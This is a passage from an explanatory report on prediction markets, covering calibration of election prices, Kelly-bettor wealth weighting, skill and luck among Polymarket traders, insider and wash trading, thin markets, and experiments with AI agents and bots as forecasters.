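That figure does not measure calibration, because a hit rate counts a favorite trading at 51 cents the same as one trading at 99 cents. Suppose the favorites in 100 races all traded at 70 cents and 98 of them won. The hit rate would be 98%, but the prices would have been far too low. If the favorites had traded at 98 cents on average, the same hit rate would be consistent with good calibration.

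Many of the races were also easy to call. About 270 members of the House won by more than 15 percentage points, and only about 70 won by 5 points or less. The platforms' count included districts where the winner led by more than 50 points. R Street Institute also reports a Reason Foundation analysis that separated races with public polls from races without them. Pollsters mostly study close races, so polling is a rough sign of competition. Kalshi's favorites won 99% of the 344 races without polls and 89% of the 210 races with them, or about 95% overall, which is a little below the platform's own figure. The 89% could reflect good or bad calibration, depending on the prices of those favorites.

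Individual upsets are no better as a test. Reuters' *Prediction markets get Democratic win right, with a few surprises* (2026) names South Carolina, where the Democrat Annie Andrews beat the Republican Darline Graham, as a notable miss. In August, a candidate with a 95% chance on Kalshi had lost a primary in Wisconsin. Luana Lopes Lara, a Kalshi co-founder, replied that "5% is not 0%", as Fortune (2026) reported. Her reply is correct, since about one in 20 such favorites should lose if the prices are accurate, but one loss can't show whether they are.

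But a platform could give the same reply after every upset, so someone eventually has to count the upsets. The Wall Street Journal, quoted in Political Wire's *Prediction Markets Keep Whiffing On Elections* (2026), pointed to surprises in Brazil, Serbia and Wisconsin, where markets had given the losers chances as high as 90%. If markets give 30 favorites a 90% chance each, about three should lose. Three losses among only five such favorites would be far too many. To tell which was the case, we also need to know how many similar favorites won.

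The New York Times more usefully compared market prices with forecasts that turn polls and other indicators into probabilities. According to the passage quoted in Political Wire's *How Accurate Were the Prediction Markets?* (2026), the markets did no better than these forecasts for most of the campaign, but did better as Election Day approached and the polls and forecasts went out of date. This fits the argument that markets respond quickly to news. It is weaker evidence that traders know much that forecasters don't, because traders could have matched the forecasts for most of the campaign by copying them.

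A national swing toward one party moves hundreds of races in the same direction, so favorites tend to win or lose together. Even a careful study of 500 races on one election night therefore provides much less evidence about calibration than a study of 500 races spread over many elections.

### Recalibrating a group of AI agents

A combined forecast from AI agents needs the same checks as a market price, whether it comes from trading, averaging or debate. Forecasts that are calibrated on one topic and at one distance from the outcome may not be calibrated on other topics or at other distances, and no single correction suits every question. The AI forecasting system that Alur and colleagues describe extremizes its forecasts with an exponent of √3, or about 1.73, which is close to the correction that Kalshi's political prices needed. The same exponent would raise an 80-cent weather price in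 the last hour to about 92%, when the real chance was nearer 72%. AI agents may also err in different ways from human traders, so the operator has to measure the agents' errors on their own past forecasts.

The past questions should resemble the new ones. Le found that the slopes for other topics were poor predictors of a topic's slopes. An operator who has settled questions only about sports therefore has little basis for correcting forecasts about elections.

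Measuring a correction also takes many questions. If the group forecasts 70% and the true frequency is 83%, about 50 independent questions near that forecast are enough to distinguish the difference from chance. If the true frequency is 73%, it takes more than 900. The operator needs this many questions for each combination of topic and distance that requires a separate correction. Questions that depend on the same election or economic news provide less evidence than the same number of independent ones.

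Recalibration may bring little benefit even when the questions are similar. Qiu and Qiu fitted a flexible correction curve to temperature markets up to the end of May 2026 and tested it on 310 events in July. None of their three accuracy scores improved by a statistically significant amount. Most prices were already nearly right, and only a small group of expensive contracts had large errors. These errors persisted in July, when bets against the expensive contracts would still have made money on paper. The gain from recalibration depends on how many forecasts are wrong and by how much. Prices in Atanasov and colleagues' market of elite forecasters were too cautious in general, and extremizing them noticeably improved the Brier score.

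In the theory of logical induction, traders would eventually make these corrections themselves. If 70-cent political contracts pay out 83% of the time, a trader who buys all of them gains an average of about 13 cents per contract. Kalshi's fee for takers on such a contract is about 1.5 cents, so fees alone don't explain why the opportunity lasted. Real traders may not have noticed the pattern, or may not have wanted to tie up their money and risk losing many related bets at once.

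The calibration theorem for logical inductors guarantees only that prices eventually become calibrated, without limiting how long that takes. Begin and colleagues ran their AI market for 50 questions at a time. Even if all 50 forecasts in a run had been close to 70%, an operator could barely have detected a calibration error of 13 percentage points.

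## Whether betting gives more weight to those who know more

Advocates of markets argue that betting gives more weight to those who know more, without anyone having to assign the weights as a poll organizer would. Traders who are right win money from traders who are wrong, so next time they can bet more and move the price further. Similarly, the hypotheses in Oesterheld and colleagues' auction lose influence when they run out of money to bid.

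Giving wealthier traders more weight helps only if money flows to the traders with the best information quickly enough to matter. A theorem about Kelly bettors shows that this can happen. Trading records from Polymarket and Kalshi are harder to interpret, because people can also make money without knowing more than others about the event.

### How Kelly bets turn accuracy into influence

*Learning Performance of Prediction Markets with Kelly Bettors* (Beygelzimer, Langford and Pennock, 2012) analyzes a market in which every trader is a Kelly bettor and nobody tries to influence the price or learn from it.

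Let p be the price. Trader i believes that the chance is qᵢ and owns a share wᵢ of all the traders' money. By the Kelly formula given earlier, the trader's order is proportional to wᵢ × (qᵢ − p), and the orders must add up to zero. Since the wealth shares add up to 1, this happens when

p = Σᵢ wᵢqᵢ

The price is therefore the average belief, weighted by wealth. Settlement then changes the weights. If the event happens, a trader's wealth is multiplied by qᵢ/p, and if it does not, by (1 − qᵢ)/(1 − p). After an event that happens, trader i's new share is

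wᵢqᵢ / Σⱼ wⱼqⱼ

This is Bayes' theorem with wealth in place of probability. Suppose an observer thinks that one of the traders has the right probabilities, and that trader i is the one with probability wᵢ. After seeing the event happen, the observer should revise wᵢ to exactly trader i's new share of the wealth.

For example, two traders have $50 each, and one thinks an event has a 90% chance of happening while the other thinks it has a 50% chance. The price is 0.70. The first trader spends $33.33 on about 47.6 Yes shares, and the second spends $14.29 on the same number of No shares. If the event happens, they end up with $64.29 and $35.71, so their wealth shares are 0.643 and 0.357. If they then give the same two probabilities for the next question, the price will be about 0.76. If the event does not happen, the first trader has $16.67 left and the next price will be about 0.57. The traders'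 probabilities are the same for both questions, so the price changes only because their wealth has changed.

Beygelzimer and colleagues also limit how far the price can trail the best trader. They measure accuracy by log loss, which adds up log(1/probability given to the actual outcome) over all the questions, so lower is better. For every trader,

market's log loss ≤ trader's log loss + log(1/w)

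where w is the trader's share of the money at the start. The proof is short. After any number of questions, the trader's share is w multiplied by e raised to the power (market's log loss − trader's log loss), and nobody can own more than all the money.

With 100 equally rich traders, the extra loss is at most log 100, or about 4.6, however many questions there are. Over 1,000 questions, the market's probability for the actual outcome is therefore typically at most 0.5% lower than the best trader's (for example, 49.8% instead of 50%). Over 50 questions, it could be about 9% lower.

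The guarantee compares the price only with individual traders. A weighted average can't go above the highest belief or below the lowest. In Galanis's example of the company with three countries, each trader starts out believing the probability is 25%, so the price would be 25% no matter how much money each one had. Weighting by wealth can favor the trader with the best judgment, but it can't combine what different traders have seen unless they also learn from each other's trades.

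### Betting more or less than Kelly

Full Kelly bets are large, so many gamblers stake only a fixed fraction of the Kelly amount. Beygelzimer and colleagues show that a trader who stakes a fraction λ acts just like a full Kelly bettor with the belief λq + (1 − λ)p, a compromise between the trader's own belief q and the price p. The price becomes an average of the traders' own beliefs weighted by λ times wealth, so cautious traders count for less even when they are right. If the 90% trader in the example bets half the Kelly amount while the other bets the full amount, the price is about 0.63 instead of 0.70.

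Small bets also slow the transfer of money. If both traders bet half as much, the price is still 0.70, but their wealth shares become 0.571 and 0.429 after the event happens. In one simulation, 100 traders with fixed beliefs bet a fifth of the Kelly amount on an event with a 50% chance. After 150 rounds, the price still swung with recent results instead of settling near 50%.

Betting too much can be worse. A trader who correctly believes each bet has a 90% chance of winning, but stakes everything each time, has a 12% chance of having any money left after 20 questions. When some traders depart from Kelly betting, a trader with worse forecasts but better-sized bets may end up with the money, and the price may become less accurate. For this reason, Beygelzimer and colleagues suggest that markets offer Kelly betting as an option.

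An operator who runs a market among AI agents can require them to bet by the Kelly rule. The agents in Begin and colleagues' market instead spend a share of their wealth equal to the gap between their confidence and the price. A Kelly bettor facing a fixed price would divide this gap by 1 − p, where p is the price in dollars. The agents' trades are therefore half the Kelly size at a price of 50 cents and a fifth of it at 80 cents, so accurate agents gain influence more slowly than under the theorem.

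### How many questions wealth needs

The same formulas show how long betting takes to separate skill from luck. Suppose every event in a series has a 70% chance. One Kelly bettor always believes 70% and another always believes 60%. When an event happens, the ratio of the better forecaster's wealth to the other's rises by a factor of 70/60, or 1.17. When it does not, the ratio falls by a factor of 30/40, or 0.75. The logarithm of the ratio rises on average by

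0.7 × log(0.70/0.60) + 0.3 × log(0.30/0.40) ≈ 0.0216

per question. A tenfold lead requires a total rise of log 10, or about 2.3, which takes about 107 questions.

| Better forecaster's belief (the true chance) | Other trader's belief | Typical number of questions for a tenfold lead | Chance that the worse forecaster is richer after 50 questions |
|---|---|---|---|
| 90% | 50% | 6 | Under 0.1% |
| 70% | 60% | 107 | 22% |
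| 70% | 65% | 409 | 32% |

Betting exposes a very bad forecaster quickly, but it can take hundreds of questions to tell a good one from a slightly better one. It takes even longer when there are many traders. If 99 traders believe 60%, one correctly believes 70%, and all start with the same amount of money, the correct trader typically needs about 213 questions to own half the total. These figures assume independent questions and full Kelly bets. Begin and colleagues' runs of 50 questions are therefore long enough for a hopeless agent to go bankrupt, but too short to rank competent ones reliably.

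A poll organizer with the same settled questions can compute Brier scores instead. In the forecasting tournament, Atanasov and colleagues found that markets and polls identified elite forecasters equally well.

### Skill and luck on Polymarket

Polymarket records every trade on a public blockchain, so researchers can check who makes money. Roberto Gómez-Cram, Yunhan Guo and colleagues did this for 1.72 million accounts and $13.76 billion of trading between 2023 and 2025, in *Prediction Market Accuracy: Crowd Wisdom or Informed Minority?* (2026).

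*Per-Market Information Leakage and Order-Flow Skill* (Nechepurenko, 2026) separates skill from luck by comparing each account's actual profit with what it might have earned by guessing. For each account, the study ran 10,000 simulations that kept the events, amounts, prices and times of its trades but chose at random whether it had bought or sold. All of an account's trades on one event switched direction together, because "Trump wins" and "Harris loses" amount to the same bet. The paper calls an account skilled if its actual profit was higher than in at least 95% of the simulations.

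By this test, 3.14% of accounts were skilled winners. Another 0.1% were market makers, who earn money by offering both to buy and to sell. Together, these two groups took a little over 30% of all gains over the three years. About 69% went to "lucky winners", the 29% of accounts that made money but didn't beat the simulations convincingly enough to rule out luck. The Jerusalem Post reports that about 60% of the lucky winners lost money when the researchers checked them on a separate set of events.

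The 3.14% figure is weak evidence of skill by itself, since an account that guesses has up to a 5% chance of passing the test. Better evidence is that 44% of the accounts that passed on one set of events also passed on another, compared with about 10% in similar tests of mutual fund managers. Because the researchers divided the events at random rather than by date, this shows that skill carried over from some events to others, but not that it lasted over time.

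The skilled accounts' trades also predicted later price changes and final outcomes. In *How are prediction markets like Polymarket more accurate than Wall Street analysts?*, Gómez-Cram writes that these traders react to news the moment it arrives, while most others add trading volume but no accuracy. If so, informed traders who start with enough money can improve prices long before betting makes them rich.

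### Making money without better forecasts

*Who Wins and Who Loses in Prediction Markets?* (Akey, Grégoire and colleagues, 2026) examined 588 million Polymarket trades worth $67 billion and found that the top 1% of winning accounts took 76.5% of the profits. Successful traders tended to post offers and wait, while unsuccessful ones accepted offers already posted. Performance persisted modestly from month to month, which Akey and colleagues think may reflect sample selection rather than skill. For example, researchers can measure monthly persistence only for accounts that trade in consecutive months, and these accounts may be unusual.

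A trader who posts offers can profit without an opinion about the event. If they buy at 68 cents from one person and sell at 72 to another, they make 4 cents whatever happens. Edelstein (2026), in *Study: You Are Almost Certainly Not Making Money At Polymarket*, reports from an earlier version of the research that traders who only posted offers were nearly 36 percentage points less likely to lose money than those who only accepted them. But the biggest losers also posted offers, according to Investments & Wealth Review's *Predictably Unprofitable* (2026), which interviewed three of the researchers.

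This kind of profit makes the evidence for skill harder to interpret. Suppose a share is worth 70 cents on average and a trader buys it for 68 by posting an offer. In the simulations, the trader would sometimes sell at 68 instead and lose 2 cents. A trader who regularly got good prices could therefore beat the simulations without predicting events better than anyone else. Gómez-Cram and colleagues put the clearest market makers in a separate class, but other skilled accounts may have earned some of their profits this way.

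Joshua Della Vedova goes further and argues that profit depends on getting a good price rather than on forecasting. In his study of 222 million trades, summarized in Quantpedia's *Who Profits from Prediction Markets?*, ordinary users picked the winning side 51.3% of the time and lost money, while automated traders picked it 49.9% of the time and earned $133 million. But the share of winning picks is a poor measure of knowledge. Someone who buys at 85 cents and wins 80% of the time is usually right but overestimates the chance, while someone who buys at 50 cents and wins 55% of the time has spotted an error in the price. The automated traders also tended to buy days earlier than ordinary users, and buying before the price moves may itself take knowledge.

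Both groups of researchers find that a few accounts make most of the money, but Gómez-Cram and colleagues attribute this to better information, while Akey and colleagues attribute it to how those accounts trade. The explanations overlap, because anyone who leaves an offer standing after important news will lose money to a better-informed trader. In the interview, Akey's co-authors said the top traders were also the fastest to react to new information.

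The Kelly theorem has no such complication because everyone trades at one price. AI agents in a market that uses the LMSR can't earn the gap between buying and selling prices either, but the agent that trades first after news still gets a better price than an equally well-informed agent that trades later.

### Active traders and one-time bettors on Kalshi

If betting gives more weight to those who know more, people who trade for profit should set the price even when most users bet on the candidates they prefer. Crane and Strumpf tested this in *Diversity, Efficiency, and Incentives in Political Prediction Markets* (2026), using records of $338 million in election bets placed on Kalshi before the 2024 US election.

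Users who made only one trade put 73% of their money on Kamala Harris and had the lowest returns. Traders who made more than 5,000 trades accounted for 79% of total volume. They put 64% of their money in the main contract on Donald Trump and had the highest returns. Among those with more than 100 trades, the direction of bets was unrelated to how the trader's home area voted, so the most active traders seem to have set their politics aside. Their higher returns are weaker evidence that they knew more, because Trump won and anyone who backed him would have done well.

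Crane and Strumpf also compared markets with different limits on betting. PredictIt limited each trader to $850 per contract, which makes a market more like a vote. PredictIt's Brier score for the presidential race was 0.219, while four markets without the cap scored between 0.166 and 0.185. We would expect this difference if large stakes let well-informed people correct the price. But the scores depend on a single outcome, and the markets differed in other ways.

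### What insiders do to the price

An insider may know more about an event than every other trader but have no record of winning bets. In April 2026, US prosecutors charged an Army master sergeant with using classified information to earn about $410,000 on Polymarket from 13 trades made before the US operation that captured Venezuelan president Nicolás Maduro.

Under the theory, such a person has little influence unless they bring a lot of money. Suppose traders with 99% of the wealth believe that an event has a 20% chance, and an insider with the other 1% is certain it will happen. If all of them are Kelly bettors, the price is 0.99 × 0.20 + 0.01 × 1, or 20.8 cents. The price moves further only if other traders notice the insider's bets and follow them. Some try to do this, and Anti-Corruption Data Collective's *Insider Risks in Polymarket Political Markets* (2026) describes AI trading bots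 that look for signs of insider betting and alert their users.

The Collective examined 66,425 bets of at least $2,500 at prices of 35 cents or less. Only 14% won overall, but 52% won in markets on military action. At those prices, at most 35% should have won, so either some bettors had inside knowledge or the prices were badly wrong for another reason. One surprise attack can make many related bets win at once, so the 52% is less certain than the number of bets suggests.

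The skill test requires accounts to have bet on many events, at least ten in the main analysis, so it cannot detect one-time insiders. Gómez-Cram and colleagues therefore searched separately and found 1,950 accounts that opened within a week before an event, bet at least $1,000 on that event alone, made at least $1,000 and then stopped trading. According to crypto.news, these accounts moved prices 7 to 12 times as much per dollar as the skilled traders did, but they bet on too few events to explain the market's general accuracy.

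Nechepurenko warns that some of these accounts may belong to curious newcomers or to experienced traders who open new accounts for privacy. The accounts also had to be profitable to be included. Their trades predict outcomes very well, but so would the trades of any group chosen because its bets paid off. The same caution applies to a wider search by Mitts and Ofir, which also used profit as a criterion. *Information Leakage at Population Scale* (2026) reports that their search flagged 210,718 account-market pairs, with about $143 million in profits.

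Even if many insiders trade, they often don't move the price enough to warn anyone else. *Whether Is Not When* (Fan, Sun and Zhao, 2026) identified 208 unscheduled geopolitical events that had Polymarket contracts. One day before the first news report, prices correctly predicted only 56% of them, compared with all 51 central-bank decisions in the study.

Fan and colleagues also divided traders' profits into what they earned by predicting whether an event would happen and what they earned by predicting when. One week before the US strike on Iran of February 28, 2026, a contract on a strike by that date cost 20 cents, and one on a strike by the end of the year cost 75 cents. Someone who bought the first contract made 80 cents, about 7 from being right that a strike would happen and 73 from being right about the date. A small group of large accounts earned most of the profit from timing. But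 their trades did not improve predictions of whether an event would happen within days beyond what the current price already provided, perhaps because the price already reflected those trades.

### Whether a skilled minority is still a crowd

Gómez-Cram and colleagues conclude that accuracy comes from an informed minority rather than the wisdom of the crowd. But their 3.14% is 54,477 accounts, far more than the few hundred forecasters in each of the tournament's polls. Even if some people own several accounts, this is a large and varied group. Nechepurenko points out that it may include sports bettors who follow injury news, analysts of cryptocurrency transactions and people who model the weather. Gómez-Cram and colleagues do not break skill down by topic, so the number of skilled traders who matter on any one question could be large or very small.

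The majority of users still matter because, as Gómez-Cram writes, their losses fund the informed minority. *The Wisdom of Large and Small Crowds* describes a trade-off in which people who trade for reasons other than information can push prices away from the truth, but without them informed traders would earn less and have less reason to gather information. AI agents have no reason to lose money for fun, so an operator has to pay the well-informed ones in some other way.

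### AI models that learn how much to bet

Wealth is a crude weight because it gives a trader the same resources on every question. An AI model may be the best of a group on medicine and the worst on law, or may happen to have the one document that answers a question. *Decentralized Aggregation of LLM Predictions via Wagering Mechanisms* (Luo, Pennock and Wang, 2026) proposes a system called WALLA, in which each model states a prediction and a wager for each question. The group's forecast is the average of the predictions, weighted by the wagers. If one model says 90% and wagers 0.20 while another says 60% and wagers 0.05, the forecast is 84%.

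Once the answer is known, each model receives

w × (s − b − c × w)

Here w is the model's wager and s is its score, which on a yes-or-no question is 1 minus the Brier score. The baseline b is the average score of the other models, weighted by their wagers, and c is a constant that Luo and colleagues set to 0.5.

Because a model's prediction affects s but not b, and the scoring rule is proper, the model does best on average by stating its true belief, whatever the others do. The term c × w makes moderate wagers worthwhile. Suppose a model expects to outscore the baseline by 0.20. A wager of 0.10 earns 0.10 × (0.20 − 0.05), or 0.015, on average. A wager of 0.20 earns 0.020, and a wager of 0.30 earns 0.015. The best wager is the expected advantage divided by 2c, and a model that expects to do worse than the others should wager nothing. Under an older rule without this term, the best wager was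 always either nothing or the maximum.

The operator may have to add money, but never more than 0.5 per question with these settings, however many models take part. In the version described here, a model with access to the others' predictions can sometimes guarantee itself a small profit when those predictions differ from one another. A second version prevents this by scoring the others' average prediction instead of averaging their scores.

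Luo and colleagues trained a small network for each model to choose that model's wagers. The network takes the model's internal state after processing the question as input, and learns from the payouts on earlier questions. The model's own predictions don't change. The table compares the resulting accuracy with that of a simple average and that of weights chosen by a central program that has access to every model's internals.

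| Test | Simple average | WALLA | Central program |
|---|---|---|---|
| Four copies of a medical model, one given a relevant research abstract | 71.7% | 87.0% | 87.8% |
| Four different models, medical exam questions | 76.5% | 81.2% | 82.7% |
| Four different models, general academic questions | 85.2% | 86.8% | 87.1% |
| Four different models, one given a relevant abstract | 76.5% | 82.1% | 84.8% |
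| The same, with another model given an irrelevant abstract | 74.6% | 81.2% | 84.4% |

The gain was largest when one copy had information that the others lacked. With eight copies and one abstract, the simple average fell to 67.2% because seven uninformed answers outweighed the informed one, while WALLA still scored 87.1%. The gain was smaller when the models differed only in ability. On the general academic questions, the best single model scored 87.2%, slightly more than WALLA.

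The networks did more than give confident models more weight. Luo and colleagues built artificial forecasting questions on which the evidence usually made the right forecast less certain. The uninformed models were the most confident, so weighting four models by their confidence did worse than a simple average. WALLA's forecasts were much closer to the correct probabilities than either method's. Its advantage over the simple average shrank as the group grew from four models to twelve.

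More accurate forecasts were not always better calibrated. In the test with four copies and one abstract, the average gap between stated confidence and actual accuracy was 9.8 percentage points for WALLA and 2.3 for the simple average. An operator might therefore need to recalibrate the combined forecast.

The experiments used models of 7 to 9 billion parameters, which are small and old by late-2026 standards, and their only forecasting questions were artificial. The networks also need questions with known answers to learn from and access to the models' internal states, which developers of commercial models don't usually provide. Luo and colleagues suggest that commercial models might instead learn to estimate their own advantage from examples in their prompts, but have not tried this.

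## What happens when few traders take part

Betting can give more weight to people who know more only if those people bet. A thin market has so few traders or so little money that a single trade moves the price a lot and errors go uncorrected. Its price may reflect one person's guess, or just the opening price.

### Why rational traders may refuse to bet

Milgrom and Stokey (1982), in *Information, Trade and Common Knowledge*, proved that under certain conditions perfectly rational traders won't trade with each other, even though having different information seems to give each of them a good reason to think the price is wrong. They illustrate this no-trade theorem with an event whose chance depends on which of five situations is real.

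| Situation | Chance that this is the real situation | Chance of the event in this situation |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 25% | 80% |
| 2 | 20% | 25% |
| 3 | 10% | 50% |
| 4 | 20% | 75% |
| 5 | 25% | 20% |

The two traders are Ann and Bob. Ann can tell only whether the situation is "1 or 2", "3 or 4", or 5. Bob can tell only whether it is 1, "2 or 3", or "4 or 5". Someone proposes a bet in which Bob pays Ann $1 if the event happens and Ann pays Bob $1 if it does not.

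Suppose the real situation is 3. Ann knows it is 3 or 4, so she puts the chance of the event at two-thirds. Bob knows it is 2 or 3, so he puts the chance at one-third. Each expects to gain 33 cents on average, so both accept if they ignore what the other's acceptance means.

If they think further, the bet falls apart:

1. In situation 1, Bob would know that the event was 80% likely and would refuse.
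2. If Ann saw "1 or 2", she could therefore work out that Bob would accept only in situation 2, where she would probably lose. So she would refuse too.
3. Bob, who sees "2 or 3", knows this. If Ann accepts, the situation can't be 2, so it must be 3, where the event has a 50% chance and he has nothing to gain.

Ann can reason the same way from situation 5 and reach the same conclusion. If they dislike risk even slightly, both refuse.

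The general theorem assumes that the traders don't enjoy risk, have no other reason to trade (such as insurance), and agree about what each piece of evidence would mean. It also assumes that everyone knows the trade is acceptable to everyone else, knows that the others know this, and so on. Under these assumptions, new private information never leads to a trade that anyone strictly prefers to not trading. Milgrom and Stokey show that prices can still adjust to reflect everyone's information without any trade. But the traders can't profit from their information, so they have no reason to gather it.

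Real people do trade, because they enjoy it, want insurance, or don't think as far ahead as Ann and Bob. But informed traders can profit on average only if somebody else loses on average. The losers may be uninformed traders, as on Polymarket, or a sponsor who pays for an automated market maker.

### How thin real markets are

The 64.7 million Kalshi trades in Le's data average about 307 per contract, but the median contract had only 47. The median was 127 in politics, 76 in sports and 35 in crypto. The median trade was for 40 contracts, while the 0.15% of trades that exceeded 10,000 contracts made up about 15% of the volume.

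Polymarket was busier, with a median of 443 trades per contract in politics and 591 in crypto, but only 64 in sports. In the dataset that Cardozo and Rivero-Wildemauwe used, about 114,000 of the 729,133 Polymarket contracts, or 16%, had no trades.

Studies of accuracy tend to leave out the markets with the least trading. Le's calibration estimates exclude contracts with fewer than 10 trades. *Market Attention and Information Quality in On-Chain Prediction Markets* (Mancino, Sevim and colleagues, 2026) began with Polymarket's 1,000 largest markets and could score 679. A price a week before the outcome counted as informative if it was within 25 cents of the final payout. About 89% of the busiest quarter of these markets passed, compared with 71% of the rest.

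This fits the idea that more trading improves prices, but the busiest markets may have had easier questions. Heavy trading also doesn't make a close race predictable. Nineteen of the busiest markets failed the test. They took 22% of all the money, mostly because of the 2024 US presidential election. A week before that election, Donald Trump's contract traded at 67 cents, which implies a 67% chance of winning. Mancino and colleagues count this as a failure because Trump won, although 67% may have been a reasonable forecast.

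### Trades that only simulate activity

Some of the recorded volume comes from wash trading, in which people trade with themselves or with partners to make a market look busy. US law prohibits it. *Network-Based Detection of Wash Trading* (Sirolly, Ma and colleagues, 2026) explains why it was attractive on Polymarket. Users could open many anonymous accounts, the platform charged no fees at the time, and traders expected it to reward active accounts with a new cryptocurrency.

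Wash traders are hard to identify because honest market makers also buy and sell repeatedly without keeping a position. Sirolly and colleagues therefore look at whom each account trades with. An account's starting score is the share of its trading that took place in markets where it closed its position before the market ended. A program then repeatedly replaces each account's score with the average of its starting score and the mean score of its trading partners.

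Suppose two accounts always close their positions and trade only with each other. Both scores start at 1 and stay there. A market maker that always closes its positions also starts at 1. Its customers, who mostly hold their shares until settlement, might start at 0.1. If they trade only with this market maker, its score falls to 0.70 and theirs rise to 0.40. The method flags trades between accounts whose scores are both high enough.

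By this method, nearly 25% of Polymarket's volume up to October 2025 looked like wash trading. The share was close to 60% in December 2024, below 5% in May 2025 and about 20% in early October 2025. It also varied by category, from 45% in sports to 17% in elections and 3% in crypto. Sirolly and colleagues stress that these are estimates, because nobody has a list of confirmed wash trades to check them against.

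Other estimates vary with the method and the markets. Fan and colleagues applied the same method to geopolitical markets and flagged 13.8% of the shares traded. *The Anatomy of a Decentralized Prediction Market* (2026) looked only for accounts that traded with themselves or quickly reversed a trade with the same partner. The median flagged share across 600 markets was 0.97%, and the highest was 22.2%. These figures are lower bounds, since a group can avoid detection by passing shares around a larger circle. Cardozo and Rivero-Wildemauwe excluded buyers who did most of their trading with very few partners. These buyers spent 3.9% of the money but made up 17.7% of accounts, perhaps because the rule also catches people who have traded only once.

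In some markets, nearly all the trading may be fake. Slashdot's *Over $600 Million In Polymarket Election Trades Took Place After Races Ended* (2026) relays a Wired report about markets on elections in Ethiopia and Romania. Researchers found $284 million of questionable trades in the Ethiopian market, and at times 99.6% of the volume in the Romanian market looked like wash trading. Polymarket told Wired that it had blocked the accounts responsible for the Ethiopian trades.

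Even honest trades can inflate measured trading volume. Polymarket's raw records include both sides of each exchange, so adding them up counts the same money twice. *Polymarket-v1 Database* (2026) removed 50–55% of the raw records because they came from addresses that only relay trades.

Volume is therefore a poor measure of how much information a price contains. Yash Kanoria, a co-author of the wash-trading study, told Fortune (2025) that wash trading adds neither liquidity nor information. It may also cost wash traders money, because outsiders sometimes accept an offer meant for a partner. Sirolly and colleagues found that groups of wash traders typically lost money overall.

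### How much money the sponsor should put in

A sponsor using the LMSR can keep a market open with only one trader, but must choose the liquidity parameter b in advance. In the earlier example, b was 100 and a trader spent about $51 to raise the price from 0.50 to 0.70. The table shows what the same purchase does with a smaller and a larger b. It also shows what a better-informed trader could earn by moving the price from 0.50 to 0.90, if 90% is the right probability.

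| | b = 10 | b = 100 | b = 1,000 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Price after the $51 purchase | 0.997 | 0.70 | 0.525 |
| Cost of moving the price from 0.50 to 0.90 | $16 | $161 | $1,609 |
| Average profit from that move | $3.70 | $36.80 | $368 |
| Sponsor's greatest possible loss | $6.90 | $69.30 | $693 |

With b = 10, one mistaken trader can push the price almost to certainty. If the true chance is 50%, anyone who knows this can bring the price back for about $7 and expect a profit of about $22. Somebody would soon do this in a busy market, but in a thin one the wrong price may stand until settlement. A trader who wants to distort the price in a thin market can therefore do so easily.

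With b = 1,000, the same mistake moves the price by only 2.5 cents, but correct trades hardly move it either. Suppose ten agents have $100 each, as in Begin and colleagues' market, and all of them know that the event will happen. If they spend all their money on Yes, the price only reaches 0.82. Someone reading that price would infer an 18% chance that the event won't happen, even though every trader knows it will.

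A sponsor therefore has to guess how much money informed traders will bring. Guessing too high also raises the sponsor's possible loss, which could be as much as $693,000 for 1,000 questions at b = 1,000.

### Small markets among people

An automated market maker helps most when traders are scarce. In Atanasov and colleagues' randomized comparison, the LMSR market's lead over the order book was especially clear on questions with little activity. This would make sense if traders in the order book sometimes had useful information but found nobody to trade with. Both markets used play money, so the experiment doesn't show whether the gain in accuracy would have been worth a sponsor's real losses.

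In *Corporate Prediction Markets* (2015), Bo Cowgill and Eric Zitzewitz studied small markets that Google, Ford and an unnamed third company ran among their employees. Although these markets had few traders and weak incentives, their forecasts had up to 25% lower mean squared error than those of the companies' own experts. Google's prices were too optimistic, but such errors tended to shrink as the markets went on. More experienced traders bet against the errors, and less skilled ones dropped out.

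Thin markets can therefore produce useful forecasts. But employees already know a good deal about their company's projects from their work, so the company doesn't have to pay them to gather that information.

### Bots that declined to trade

Programs don't necessarily trade more than people do. Since 2021, Sarah Rajtmajer and colleagues have run markets in which trained bots, which are not language models, bet on whether a published finding in social science will replicate (whether a new study will find the same result). Each bot represents a paper whose replication result is already known, and compares it with the paper being bet on across 41 features, such as p-values and the number of authors. The bot buys shares only if the two papers are similar enough and the price is acceptable. Its own paper's result determines whether it buys "will replicate" or "will not replicate" shares. In training,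 bots that make money survive and produce slightly altered copies of themselves.

In *A Synthetic Prediction Market for Estimating Confidence in Published Work* (2021), the bots traded on only 68 of 192 papers, or 35%. The market was 89% accurate on those 68. No bot bet on the other 124 because they weren't similar enough to papers the bots had seen. If a user guessed on those by tossing a coin, the accuracy across all 192 papers would be about 64%.

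Declining to trade can be useful, because it shows the user that the market has no information. But an untouched LMSR price stays at 0.50, which looks like a forecast of even odds, so an operator should report the number of trades along with the price.

Adding people to a market can lead bots to trade. *A prototype hybrid prediction market for estimating replicability of published work* (Chakravorti, Fraleigh and colleagues, 2023) describes markets on 12 more papers, run first with bots alone and then with graduate students trading alongside them. No bot traded in five of the 12 bot-only markets. When people joined, bots began to trade in four of those five.

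The extra trading did little to improve accuracy. The average gap between price and outcome was 0.552 for the bots alone and 0.497 for the mixed markets. A price left at 0.50 always has a gap of 0.50, so the mixed markets did about as well as a market where nobody trades. In the seven markets where bots traded without people, the average gap was 0.59, worse than if they had not traded. Twelve papers are too few to support a firm conclusion, but these results are much weaker than the 89% in the earlier test.

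For a larger experiment, Chakravorti, Fraleigh and colleagues (2026, *Human-AI Collaboration for Estimating Scientific Replicability*) chose settings that made the bots take part. They rejected any settings under which bots hardly traded, and gave each bot enough cash to last the whole 12 hours. All 30 bot-only markets now produced a forecast, and all 30 predicted that the finding would replicate, at prices between 61 and 76 cents, but only 17 of the findings did. The average price was 67 cents for findings that replicated and 66 cents for those that did not, so the prices barely distinguished the two groups.

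Adding people lowered the average error in four of the six academic fields and raised it in the other two. Some of these people also declined to trade, although the organizers gave them money to bet with and required at least three trades before they could collect their winnings.

Language models may have the opposite problem and trade when they have nothing to add. In *PredictionMarketBench*, Arora and Malpani (2026) replayed four sets of Kalshi markets for a small, older model, GPT-4.1-nano, and for a program that traded at random. Each started with $1,000 per set. The model traded 2,077 contracts and lost $111, although its instructions told it to trade only when it saw a clear advantage. The random program traded 83 contracts and lost $5. Both lost 5 or 6 cents per contract, so the model lost more mainly because it traded about 25 times as much. A stronger model might do better, but an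 operator can't assume that more trading by AI agents means more information.

### Paying agents to investigate

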